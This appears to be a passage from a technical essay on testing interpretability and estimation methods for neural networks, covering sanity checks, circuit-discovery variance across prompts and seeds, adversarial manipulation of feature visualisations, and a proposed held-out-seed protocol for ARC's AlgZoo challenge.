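Some methods search for an explanation that fits instead of calculating one by a fixed formula, so they have more opportunity to find structure that isn't there. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced one such method, distributed alignment search. The user proposes an algorithm the network might be following, and the method searches for a rotation of a layer's activations that gives each of the algorithm's variables its own set of coordinates. The score is the share of interchange interventions on those coordinates that produce the output the algorithm predicts.

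*Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search* describes a trial on a BERT language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another when either may contain a negation. Distributed alignment search scored 0.95 on the trained model and 0.36 to 0.39 on models with random weights. It still scored 0.947 when only the output layer was random. The score fell to 0.68 when the next layer was random too, and to about 0.35 once the random layers extended well below the layer being analyzed.

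The low score on a random network is weaker evidence than it seems, because that network scored only 0.333 on the task itself, which is what a network would get by always giving the same answer. If its output rarely changes, interventions will fail whatever rotation the search finds. A more convincing control kept the trained model but replaced the proposed algorithm with one based on random variables. The search then scored 0.50, no better than chance.

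These controls depend on limiting the search to rotations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can match any algorithm if the mapping is unrestricted. In its experiments, a flexible nonlinear mapping scored 100% on randomly initialised language models that could not do the task.

Even linear mappings can produce false explanations of trained models. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model in which one direction in the activations separates masculine from feminine subjects and another controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A mapping that ties the two directions together makes it look as if the subject's gender determines the verb's number, though the model never uses gender for that. The paper also reports such false features in real models, in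 tests of grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

A random network is unlikely to reveal this problem, since it has no direction that reliably controls the verb. Mild weight noise probably won't reveal it either, because it leaves both directions largely intact. A more informative test is to search for an algorithm that the trained model clearly doesn't follow, such as choosing the verb's number by the subject's gender, and see whether the method still reports finding it.

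Another control randomises the explanation method instead of the network. Sparse autoencoders are small networks that break activations into a long list of features, most of them inactive at any time. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares fully trained autoencoders with versions that stay partly random. In one version, training could adjust the random feature directions only slightly. The language model worked about as well with activations reconstructed by this version as with those from a fully trained autoencoder, and sometimes better. Good scores on such measures are therefore weak evidence that the model uses the features.

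### What small changes can test

Total randomisation shows only whether the trained weights matter to the explanation. Smaller changes can show whether the explanation changes by the right amount.

For a linear model, the gradient heatmap is simply the list of weights, as Adebayo and colleagues point out, so we can calculate how much it should change. If noise has a standard deviation of σ times the typical weight and there are many weights, the cosine similarity between the old and new heatmaps is about

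$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}$$

which is 0.995 at σ = 0.1, 0.89 at σ = 0.5 and 0.71 at σ = 1. A method whose similarity stays at 1 when σ = 1 is ignoring the weights. A method that drops to 0.3 at σ = 0.1 is adding noise of its own. Both could pass a test with fully random weights if the first reacts only to extreme changes.

Networks with ReLUs have no such simple formula, and a small change in the weights can abruptly change a correct explanation. Take a neuron that computes ReLU($w_1 x_1 - w_2 x_2$), with both weights equal to 1 and inputs of 1 and 0.99. Its output is 0.01 and its gradient is (1, −1). If noise lowers $w_1$ to 0.98, the output and the gradient both become 0. The gradient heatmap goes blank even though the output changed by only 0.01, and both heatmaps correctly show the effect of a tiny change in the inputs.

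A tester should therefore turn the explanation into a prediction and check it on every noisy copy. For a heatmap, the tester could blur the regions marked as important and measure how far the copy's score falls. These predictions are numerical, so the tester can score them like any other estimate.

Rescaling a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights so that the network's function stays the same provides an exact test of stability. An explanation in terms of inputs and outputs should also stay the same. The gradient with respect to the input passes this test, but a method that ranks connections by the size of their weights fails.

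### Weights altered on purpose

Feature visualisation explains a neuron by showing the images that activate it most, either real photographs or synthetic images. *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization* (Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues) shows that this method can be misled by training the network further, with one objective that preserves its answers and another that changes the visualisations. *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky, 2026) extends the attack to change both the real and the synthetic images at once, with a loss of less than one percentage point in accuracy.

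A manipulation can preserve a network's accuracy and still change its computation. In an earlier version of the study, Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024) ranked images by how strongly each channel (a group of neurons that detect the same pattern across an image) responded to them, before and after the manipulation. In the fifth layer of one network, the rank correlation was 0.75, so the channels still responded to images in much the same order and the new visualisations were misleading. In the fourth layer it was −0.28, so the new visualisations reflected a real change in the channels.

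This manipulation left circuits partly intact. In an example from the fifth layer, at least half of the circuit's channels in each earlier layer remained part of it. A second manipulation, which targeted circuits directly, lowered the correlation between old and new importance scores from nearly 1 to about 0.6, while the channel that the circuit was meant to explain behaved much as before. It worked less well when applied to several circuits at once. The training may have moved the computation to other channels or only distorted the scores. Running the old circuit alone in the altered network would help show which happened.

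Random noise is very unlikely to produce such alterations. Suppose that misleading a method requires moving 432 weights in one particular direction by the typical length of the noise, about 21σ. The chance of a random draw doing this is about 1 in 10^95. Many different directions might work, which would raise the chance. But someone can train the network specifically to mislead the method, so passing tests on thousands of noisy copies doesn't show that the method will withstand deliberate changes.

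### When one fixed network gives many circuits

An explanation can also change while the network stays the same. Circuit discovery usually scores each connection by how much replacing the activation passing through it changes the output, averages the scores over many prompts, and keeps the highest-scoring connections. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) studied how much the resulting circuit varies when the weights stay fixed, using three language models.

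They first calculated exact scores for GPT-2 small. The standard deviation of a connection's score across prompts was often about half its mean. With a commonly used fast approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

They measured the overlap between circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. When they redrew the prompts at random from the same dataset, the average overlap was 0.56 across all models and tasks. New prompts from the same generator gave 0.79, and paraphrased prompts gave 0.80.

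Analysis choices alone had an even larger effect in some cases. On a task that requires completing a date range with a later year, Méloux and colleagues varied how they approximated, averaged and replaced activations in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Two of the resulting circuits, with 10 and 28 connections, shared only three (an overlap of 0.086), yet each disagreed with the full model on about 20% of prompts. The other two tasks are less informative about this model. Their circuits disagreed with it on about 70% of prompts or more, so there was little reason to trust any of them.

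Circuits with low overlap may still describe the same mechanism, because several sets of connections may work equally well, or a few borderline connections may appear in some circuits and not others. Méloux and colleagues tested only one family of approximations on three simple language tasks, and their overlap index counts minor and crucial connections equally. They suggest redrawing the prompts at least 100 times and calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 0.8, a threshold they describe as tentative.

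Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a way to remove the unstable parts. They delete each example from the dataset with probability *p*, run any circuit discovery method on what is left, and repeat this 1,000 times. A component enters the circuit only if it appears in more than a share τ of the runs. They prove, with 99.9% confidence, that its place in the circuit would survive any *r* additions, deletions or substitutions in the dataset, where

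$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln(1.5 - \tau)}{\ln p} \right\rfloor$$

The brackets mean rounding down. With their usual settings for images, *p* = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the guarantee covers one edit. Covering five edits at the same τ requires deleting about 89% of the examples in each run, which is practical only with a large dataset.

On three language tasks, the certified circuits matched the accuracy of ordinary ones with 38% to 75% fewer connections. For images, accuracy rose from 83% to 95% with about half as many components. But Anani and colleagues tested each class's circuit only on images of that class, so a circuit that always answered "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles. On one set of difficult photographs, the full network was right 7% of the time, while the certified circuits were right 94% of the time, which suggests that some of the gain comes from a bias towards the expected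 answer.

The guarantee covers changes to the dataset, not to the weights or the analysis settings. But a similar vote over noisy copies can give one for weights. Suppose a tester adds equal Gaussian noise to the parent many times, runs circuit discovery on every copy, and finds a connection in a share *q* of them, with *q* above one half. By a standard result on this kind of voting, the connection will keep its majority after any change to the parent's weights shorter than

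$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(q)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. This covers deliberate changes as well as random ones, but only small ones. At *q* = 0.95 the limit is 1.64σ, about 8% of the typical length of the noise in a 432-parameter network and 0.005% in a network with a billion weights. It also applies to the vote, so a single run of circuit discovery on the parent has no such protection.

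### Measuring the spread on the parent first

Before testing an explanation method on noisy copies, a researcher should run it repeatedly on the unaltered parent, with fresh prompts and fresh random seeds each time. The variation between these runs comes from the method. If the researcher then runs the method *R* times on each noisy copy and averages the scores for one connection, the variance between copies is

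$$s_{\text{copies}}^2 = s_{\text{network}}^2 + \frac{s_{\text{method}}^2}{R}$$

Here $s_{\text{method}}$ is the spread between runs on the same network, and $s_{\text{network}}$ is the spread due to real differences between the copies.

For example, suppose a connection has an average score of 1, and the method is run once per copy on 100 prompts. With the fast approximation, the score's standard deviation across prompts can easily be 1, in which case the method alone produces a spread of 0.1 between runs. If the copies show a spread of 0.11, only 17% of the variance comes from the weights. If exact scores had a standard deviation of 0.5 across prompts, the method's spread would be 0.05, and 79% of the variance in the copies' scores would come from the weights for the same observed spread of 0.11. Adding noise to the weights can also make a copy's scores vary more from prompt to prompt, so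 it is safer to run the method at least twice on each copy than to assume that the parent's spread applies.

The same comparison works for whole circuits. If circuits from two runs on the parent overlap by 0.56 on average, an overlap of 0.55 between the parent's circuit and a copy's is no evidence that the noise changed anything. Using identical prompts for the parent and the copy makes real differences easier to detect, but borderline connections can still drop out, so the researcher should publish the scores as well as the circuits. The researcher should also use the same analysis settings for every network and, if several settings are reasonable, repeat the whole comparison with each.

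If the copies do add to the spread, the next step is to find out whether their computation changed, using interventions on the activations.

| Explanations vary more across copies than across runs on the parent? | Interventions show a changed computation? | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | The explanation holds for these copies |
| Yes | No | The method reacts to weight changes that don't matter |
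| No | Yes | The method misses a real change, or varies too much between runs to show it |
| Yes | Yes | The method may be tracking the change, if both occur in the same copies |

The control copies with a deliberately cut circuit can also be used to check the method's sensitivity. If the cut changes the method's results by no more than they already vary on the parent, the method needs more prompts or more runs before it is worth testing with mild noise.

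## Finding out whether a method fits only one trained model

A method can score well on thousands of noisy copies and still work for only one trained network, because the copies share that network's quirks. Suppose an estimator makes two approximations, and on the original network one raises the estimate by 3 percentage points and the other lowers it by 3. The errors cancel by coincidence in the original and nearly cancel in every mildly noisy copy. In a network trained from another seed, the errors might be +3 and +2, making the estimate 5 points too high.

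### How a method gets fitted to its parent

A method often starts to fit only the parent network while the researcher is working out how that network computes its answers. To explain $M_{16,10}$, researchers at the Alignment Research Center looked at its weights and picked out neurons 2 and 4, the nearly isolated pair, then neurons 6, 7 and 1. The numbering is arbitrary, because reordering the hidden neurons doesn't change what a network computes.

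An estimator with "neurons 2 and 4" written into its code would still work on every noisy copy. A quick way to catch this is to shuffle the hidden neurons of a few copies, moving each neuron's weights with it, and check that the estimate stays the same. This check doesn't catch a search rule that finds suitable neurons only in networks like the parent.

Approximations can also be specific to one parent. ARC's two estimates for the 32-parameter $M_{4,3}$ rely on approximate symmetries among its weights, and ARC measured the estimates' error on noisy copies of that network. If two of the parent's weights are 1.00 and 1.02, noise with σ = 0.05 will usually leave them less than 0.1 apart, but the corresponding weights in a network trained from another seed may not be close.

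A threshold that suits only the parent is harder to spot. A researcher might ignore all connections weaker than some threshold, try several thresholds on the noisy copies and keep the best. If the parent happens to have a clear gap between its weak and strong connections, new copies will have roughly the same gap, so tests on them will support the choice.

Testing on new copies does correct for trying many versions of a method on the same test set. With 100 copies, the measured mean squared error (MSE) has a relative uncertainty of about 14%. If a researcher tries 20 equally good versions and their measured scores vary independently, the best one will look about 26% better than it is. AIcrowd guards against this in ARC's contest by making each team designate one submission before the final run on unseen networks. That submission decides the team's rank, even if another did better on the public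 leaderboard. The contest's networks have independent random weights, so each new network is also a new parent, whereas new noisy copies of $M_{16,10}$ all have the same parent.

### Error between parents and error among copies

The signed error of an estimate on copy *j* of parent *i* has three parts:

$$e_{ij} = m + u_i + v_{ij}$$

Here *m* is the method's average error over all parents and copies, $u_i$ is the extra error shared by all copies of parent *i*, and $v_{ij}$ is the error that varies among the copies of that parent. If τ² is the variance of *u* and ω² is the variance of *v*, the MSE over many parents is *m*² + τ² + ω².

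With only one parent, *m* + $u_1$ is a single number, the average error on its copies. Drawing more copies measures this number more precisely, but can't show how much of it is specific to the parent and doesn't help estimate τ².

Subtracting the average error on the first parent's copies from every estimate lowers the MSE on those copies to ω², but it may not improve the method on other parents. On a different parent's copies, the error becomes $u_i - u_1 + v_{ij}$, so the expected MSE is 2τ² + ω². If τ is 2 percentage points and ω is 0.5, the MSE is 0.000025 on the first parent's copies and 0.000825 elsewhere, or 33 times as high. For copies with a mean accuracy of 90% and a spread of 3 points, the method would appear as accurate as sampling about 3,600 inputs on the first parent's copies, but only as accurate as sampling 108 on other parents' copies. The correction makes the method worse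 on other parents whenever |*m*| < τ.

A similar calculation shows how much evidence a set of copies provides. Let ρ be the correlation between the squared errors on two copies of the same parent. Averaging *n* quantities with variance *V* and correlation ρ gives a variance of *V*(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*, instead of the *V*/*n* that independent quantities would give. If a tester scores *n* copies of each of *P* parents, the average is therefore as precise as one from

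$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{Pn}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent networks, each from a different parent. Nobody appears to have measured ρ for an estimator on ARC's networks. The values in this table are illustrative, with 0.5 as the main example:

| Design | Networks scored | Independent networks if ρ = 0.1 | If ρ = 0.5 | If ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 copies of one parent | 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
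| 200 copies of each of 5 parents | 1,000 | 47.8 | 10.0 | 5.6 |
| 10 copies of each of 5 parents | 50 | 26.3 | 9.1 | 5.5 |
| 3 copies of each of 5 parents | 15 | 12.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 |

At ρ = 0.5, a thousand copies of one parent count as about 2 independent networks, and 200 copies of each of five parents count as about 10. With *P* parents, the equivalent number of independent networks cannot exceed *P*/ρ, so most of the value of a new parent comes from its first few copies. Even ten copies of each of five parents are much more informative than a thousand copies of one.

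The formula assumes that the tester picked the parents at random. If someone developed the method on a parent, that parent is a biased choice, and its copies are even weaker evidence about other networks than the table suggests.

Even five parent models give only a rough estimate of how much the error varies between them. If the errors are normally distributed across parent models, the 95% confidence interval for their standard deviation runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured value.

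### How much seeds change a trained network

If networks from different seeds all worked the same way, τ would be small and one parent would be enough. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that most circuit analyses examine a single model, so when researchers find a circuit in GPT-2 Small, they typically don't know whether it exists in a version trained from another seed.

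He and colleagues compared circuits across 30 recurrent networks trained from different seeds. Each network had six hidden units and was trained to track whether the number of ones so far in a binary sequence was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. For interchange interventions to succeed more than 90% of the time, ten networks needed a circuit of two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four. An estimator that assumed two units always carry the answer would be wrong about 20 of the 30 networks.

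Another test used five GPT-2 models that share a training recipe and differ only in seed. The models had to complete sentences that name two people and end just as one of them hands something to the other. Every model chose the recipient's name at least 98.9% of the time. At the 90% threshold, two attention heads were enough in all five models. At 95%, some models needed two and others three. This difference could come from a small difference in success rates, because a circuit that falls just short of the threshold needs another head.

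The most extensive comparison comes from Huang and Rajan, whose Harvard study covers 3,400 recurrent networks on four tasks, with groups of 50 trained on the same task. They compared the networks in three ways:

- the distance between their recurrent weight matrices, after allowing for different orderings of the neurons
- the way their hidden states evolve over time
- their outputs on sequences twice as long as those used in training

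Harder tasks made networks trained from different seeds more similar in how their hidden states evolved and how they behaved on the long sequences, but less similar in their weights. Larger networks were more alike on all three measures, as were networks trained with a penalty that favoured sparse or low-rank weights.

An estimator that relies on particular patterns of weights may therefore fail on a new seed even if the hidden states evolve similarly. Networks like $M_{16,10}$, with only 16 hidden neurons, may also vary more between seeds than larger ones. This is uncertain, since Huang and Rajan used different tasks and a different activation function.

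### A conclusion that depends on the seed

In *Shortcut Before Circuit*, Liao and Liang (2026) describe a case where the random seed changed the conclusion. They trained transformers with 26 million parameters on a made-up language in which each document gives an item the same value several times, then a new value once. The model has to give the current value. Choosing the most recent value and choosing the rarest one always give the same answer in training, so accuracy can't show which rule a model uses.

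To tell the rules apart, they edited documents so that the old value appeared once and the current value many times, without changing which came last. They then measured how often the edit moved a model's preference towards the old value, as would be expected if the model favours rare values. They tried 25 combinations of repetition count and distance between the last update and the question, with three seeds for each. All 75 models were at least 99.9% accurate.

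In 13 of the 25 combinations, the share of documents on which the preference moved towards the rare value differed by more than 0.3 between seeds. In the most extreme case, the three seeds gave 0.098, 0.477 and 0.977. Each figure came from 400 documents, with a standard error of at most 0.025. A researcher who had trained only the first model would have confidently concluded that it does not favour rare values, and one who had trained only the third would have concluded the opposite.

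Testing more documents on one model could not have revealed the problem. Estimated from the three figures, the correlation between results on documents tested on the same model is about 0.6. At that correlation, by the formula for independent networks, 400 documents from one model count as fewer than two independent observations of what this training recipe produces. The estimate is rough because it uses only three seeds, and this case was the most extreme of the 25.

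Liao and Liang designed the language so that the training data favours neither rule. We should expect less variation when the data favours one. Some of their findings did hold across seeds. For example, the circuit for retrieving values formed earlier in training when the old value appeared more often.

Later checkpoints from the same training run were a poor substitute for new seeds because they varied too little. Once the circuit had formed, the share of documents typically had a standard deviation of only 0.069 across checkpoints.

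On ARC's task, two networks could follow different rules that give the same answer on almost every Gaussian input, and so have the same accuracy. An estimator that assumes nothing about the rule could succeed on both networks, but one built around the first network's rule might fail on the second.

### Different circuits can share a function

Differences in structure can make differences in computation look larger than they are. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits extracted for common and rare words looked different but worked on each other's inputs. A smaller trial on matching verbs to their subjects gave the same pattern in all five language models. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that a circuit search returns one of many equally good descriptions each time it runs. The variation that He and colleagues found in circuit size, or that Huang and Rajan found in weights, may therefore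 overstate how often an estimator would fail.

Bayat Makou and colleagues compared circuits within single models, where a connection found with one set of words can be tested directly on another set. That direct test isn't possible between models trained from different seeds, because the fifth attention head in one has no particular relation to the fifth in another. They showed that two circuits can look different and do the same thing, but not how often this happens in separately trained networks. Biderman and colleagues also cite Tigges and colleagues, who found consistent high-level mechanisms across training checkpoints and model sizes.

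To test an estimator, nobody needs to decide whether two networks use the same mechanism. The tester can measure its error on both.

### Smoothed analysis as a stronger standard

A method can have a low average error over a few seeds and still make large errors on some networks. Computer scientists have a stricter standard called smoothed analysis. Spielman and Teng (2001) introduced it in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms* to explain the success of the simplex method, an algorithm for linear programming problems, which involve maximizing a linear quantity under linear constraints. The constraints define a region with flat sides, and the algorithm moves from corner to corner until it reaches the best one. It is usually fast, but researchers have specially constructed problems on which it takes an exponential number of steps.

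Spielman and Teng, in a later survey also titled *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, compare three measures of an algorithm's running time *T* on inputs *x* of a given size:

$$C_{\text{worst}} = \max_x T(x), \qquad C_{\text{average}} = \mathbb{E}_r[T(r)], \qquad C_{\text{smooth}} = \max_x \mathbb{E}_r\left[T(x + \sigma\|x\| r)\right]$$

Here *r* is random, and the factor ‖*x*‖ scales the noise to the size of the input. In the smoothed measure, an adversary chooses the worst input, then random noise alters it slightly. The measure becomes the worst case as σ approaches zero, and the average case when σ is so large that the noise is much larger than the input.

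Spielman and Teng proved that a version of the simplex method takes an expected number of steps polynomial in the size of the problem and in 1/σ, where σ measures the size of the noise. The guarantee weakens as the noise shrinks. A geometric bound central to the proof is proportional to 1/σ⁶, so halving the noise multiplies the bound by 64. *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)* (2020) notes that the approach has been most effective for algorithms that seem very slow only on highly contrived inputs.

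To apply the idea to estimators, let *q*(θ) be the squared error on a network with weights θ, and let *z* be the noise:

| Test | Quantity measured | Choice of parent |
|---|---|---|
| ARC's noise test | $\mathbb{E}_z[q(\theta_0 + \sigma z)]$ | One known parent, $\theta_0$ |
| Seed family | $\mathbb{E}_s[q(\theta_s)]$ | Average over training seeds |
| Seeds with noise | $\mathbb{E}_s\mathbb{E}_z[q(\theta_s + \sigma z)]$ | Average over training seeds |
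| Smoothed analysis | $\max_\theta \mathbb{E}_z[q(\theta + \sigma z)]$ | The worst parent |

The AlgZoo noise test averages over noise but does not take the maximum over parent networks. The equivalent for the simplex method would be to tune the algorithm on one linear program and then time it on slightly altered versions of that program.

ARC's contest on random networks is closer to average-case analysis. Spielman and Teng object that strong average-case results don't show that an algorithm works well near any particular input, because the inputs near it make up only a tiny share of all random inputs. Similarly, good performance on random networks doesn't show that a method works near a trained one.

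The matching sampling principle is closer to the smoothed standard. The Alignment Research Center requires the estimator to succeed for all weights θ, on average over a random context, which can be noise. The main difference is that the estimator gets advice written for each θ, while the simplex method gets no advice specific to the problem it is solving.

Without advice, a standard that takes the maximum over all possible weights is probably too strict. Winer, of the Alignment Research Center, notes that most cryptographers believe any algorithm can be disguised so well that no efficient observer can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. Adding noise to the weights doesn't necessarily remove the disguise, because a network can represent digital logic with margins between 0 and 1 wide enough that small changes in the weights don't alter any answer.

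A tester can instead take the worst result among networks that a stated training procedure produces. This test is weaker than smoothed analysis, especially with few seeds. If a method succeeds on all five randomly chosen seeds, it could still fail on up to 45% of seeds, at 95% confidence. To bring that limit below 5%, the method would have to succeed on 59 out of 59 seeds.

Testing on a few deliberately unusual parent networks can help find failures that don't appear in networks trained from ordinary seeds. One such parent is ARC's published hand-built network with 22 hidden neurons, which suits any method that accepts networks of different widths.

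### A two-stage test on a small budget

A researcher can use one parent for development and save the others for a final test. For ARC's challenge, the procedure would be:

1. Develop the method on $M_{16,10}$, which AlgZoo provides as `example_2nd_argmax()`, with as many noisy copies as needed. Don't examine the other seeds.
2. Freeze the method, including its thresholds, its computing budget, the procedure for preparing advice, the rule for choosing σ, and the score that will count as success.
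3. Load the five extra networks with `zoo_2nd_argmax(16, 10, seed=seed)`, setting the seed to 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Prepare advice for each with the frozen procedure.
4. Draw ten noisy copies of each network, choosing σ from the copies' accuracies alone, and run the estimator on them.
5. Publish the MSE for each seed, the average and the worst, next to sampling, the constant guess and the linear prediction.

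The Alignment Research Center says that a good method for $M_{16,10}$ should also work well on these five networks.

In step 2, the researcher freezes the procedure for preparing advice, not the advice itself. A method may require knowing which neurons track the running maximum, and the researcher can reasonably find them again in each new network. If a person has to do this, the researcher should write the instructions before looking at the new seeds and report how long the work took. Ideally, someone else should follow the instructions. The baselines also need each parent's own average accuracy and regression slopes.

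Networks trained from different seeds tend to have similar accuracies, so noise must also be added to their weights. If their accuracies averaged 95% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, guessing 95% for every network would be about as accurate as estimating each network's accuracy from 1,900 sampled inputs. A test therefore needs new seeds to vary the networks' mechanisms and noise to vary their accuracies.

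When each new parent requires a training run, the best number of copies per parent depends on the costs. If obtaining a parent costs $C_p$ and scoring one copy costs $C_c$, the most precise average for a fixed budget comes from

$$n = \sqrt{\frac{C_p}{C_c} \cdot \frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

copies of each parent. At an illustrative ρ of 0.5, this is 10 if a parent costs as much as scoring 100 copies. AlgZoo's five seeds are already trained, so the tester can afford more. Ten copies leave an uncertainty of about 45% in the MSE for a single seed. This is enough to detect a 33-fold failure like the one in the calibration example, but a factor of two would require perhaps 100 copies per seed.

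Researchers can use each held-out network for a fair test only once. If they change the method after seeing its score on seed 0, that network becomes part of the development set. They can use the networks gradually, testing on seed 0 first and saving the other four for later versions of the method. Once all five have influenced the method, they need to train more networks.

The five networks also differ from $M_{16,10}$ in their training code, which ARC standardised after training $M_{16,10}$. ARC describes the corresponding network in the official collection as "probably fairly similar" but has not analysed it. A method that works on $M_{16,10}$ may therefore fail on all five seeds because the training code changed. The researcher can check this by repeating the whole development process on one of the five networks and testing the resulting method on the other four.

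### Reading the results

| Copies of the development parent | Copies of unseen seeds | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Low error | Low error on all | The method works on networks from this training procedure, as far as five seeds can show |
| Low error | High error on all | The method fits the development parent, or the training code changed something it relies on |
| Low error | High error on some | The method relies on structure that only some seeds have |
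| High error | High error on all | The method is inadequate, or the noise is too strong |
| High error | Low error on all | The development parent may be unusually hard, or its noise stronger than that of the seeds |

"Low error" here means a lower MSE than sampling and both trivial baselines have at the same budget. For the last two rows, scoring the method on the unaltered networks and on copies with weaker noise will show whether the noise caused the result.

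If a method works on perturbed copies but fails on networks trained from other seeds, the explanation of the parent may still be correct. For example, neurons 2 and 4 may track the running maximum in $M_{16,10}$ even if no other seed has such a pair. The failure shows that the method in its current form can't produce estimates for other networks.

To find the cause, the researcher can take a seed where the method failed and redo the parent-specific steps by hand, such as choosing neurons and setting thresholds, while leaving the estimator unchanged. Whatever the result, that seed is then no longer a fair test. If the error on new copies of that seed's network is low, the estimator works but lacks an automatic way to prepare its advice. If the error stays high, the approximations probably don't hold for that network.

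When a method fails on only some seeds, the average error can hide this. Four seeds with an MSE of 0.00002 and one with 0.002 average about 0.0004, which isn't close to the error on any of the five. The researcher should look for a structural difference between the seeds that predicts which ones fail, then test the prediction on new seeds.

### When noise is still the right test

If a method fails on mildly noisy copies of the parent network, that is a strong warning that it may fit only the parent, and the test requires no new training. Wu's estimator looked almost perfect on the parent, but tests on noisy copies revealed its error. A researcher who finds such a failure can fix the method before using up any held-out seeds.

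Researchers can also add noise to models they cannot retrain. An outside researcher with the weights of a large language model usually has neither the training data nor the computing power to repeat the training run, but can make a noisy copy in minutes. For small language models there are alternatives to noise, such as the five GPT-2 models from the Mistral project that He and colleagues used. A researcher could develop a method on one of these and test it on the other four, with a few noisy copies of each.

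Sometimes a method only needs to work on one model. Biderman and colleagues point out that researchers who study a phenomenon across seeds treat the details of each seed as noise to average over. For a company that wants to know how often its deployed model will fail, those details are part of the answer. The company needs an accurate estimate for that model, even if the estimator wouldn't work on models it never trained. Noisy copies of the deployed model are then a more relevant test than models trained from other seeds, provided the researcher doesn't tune the method on the copies used for the final score.
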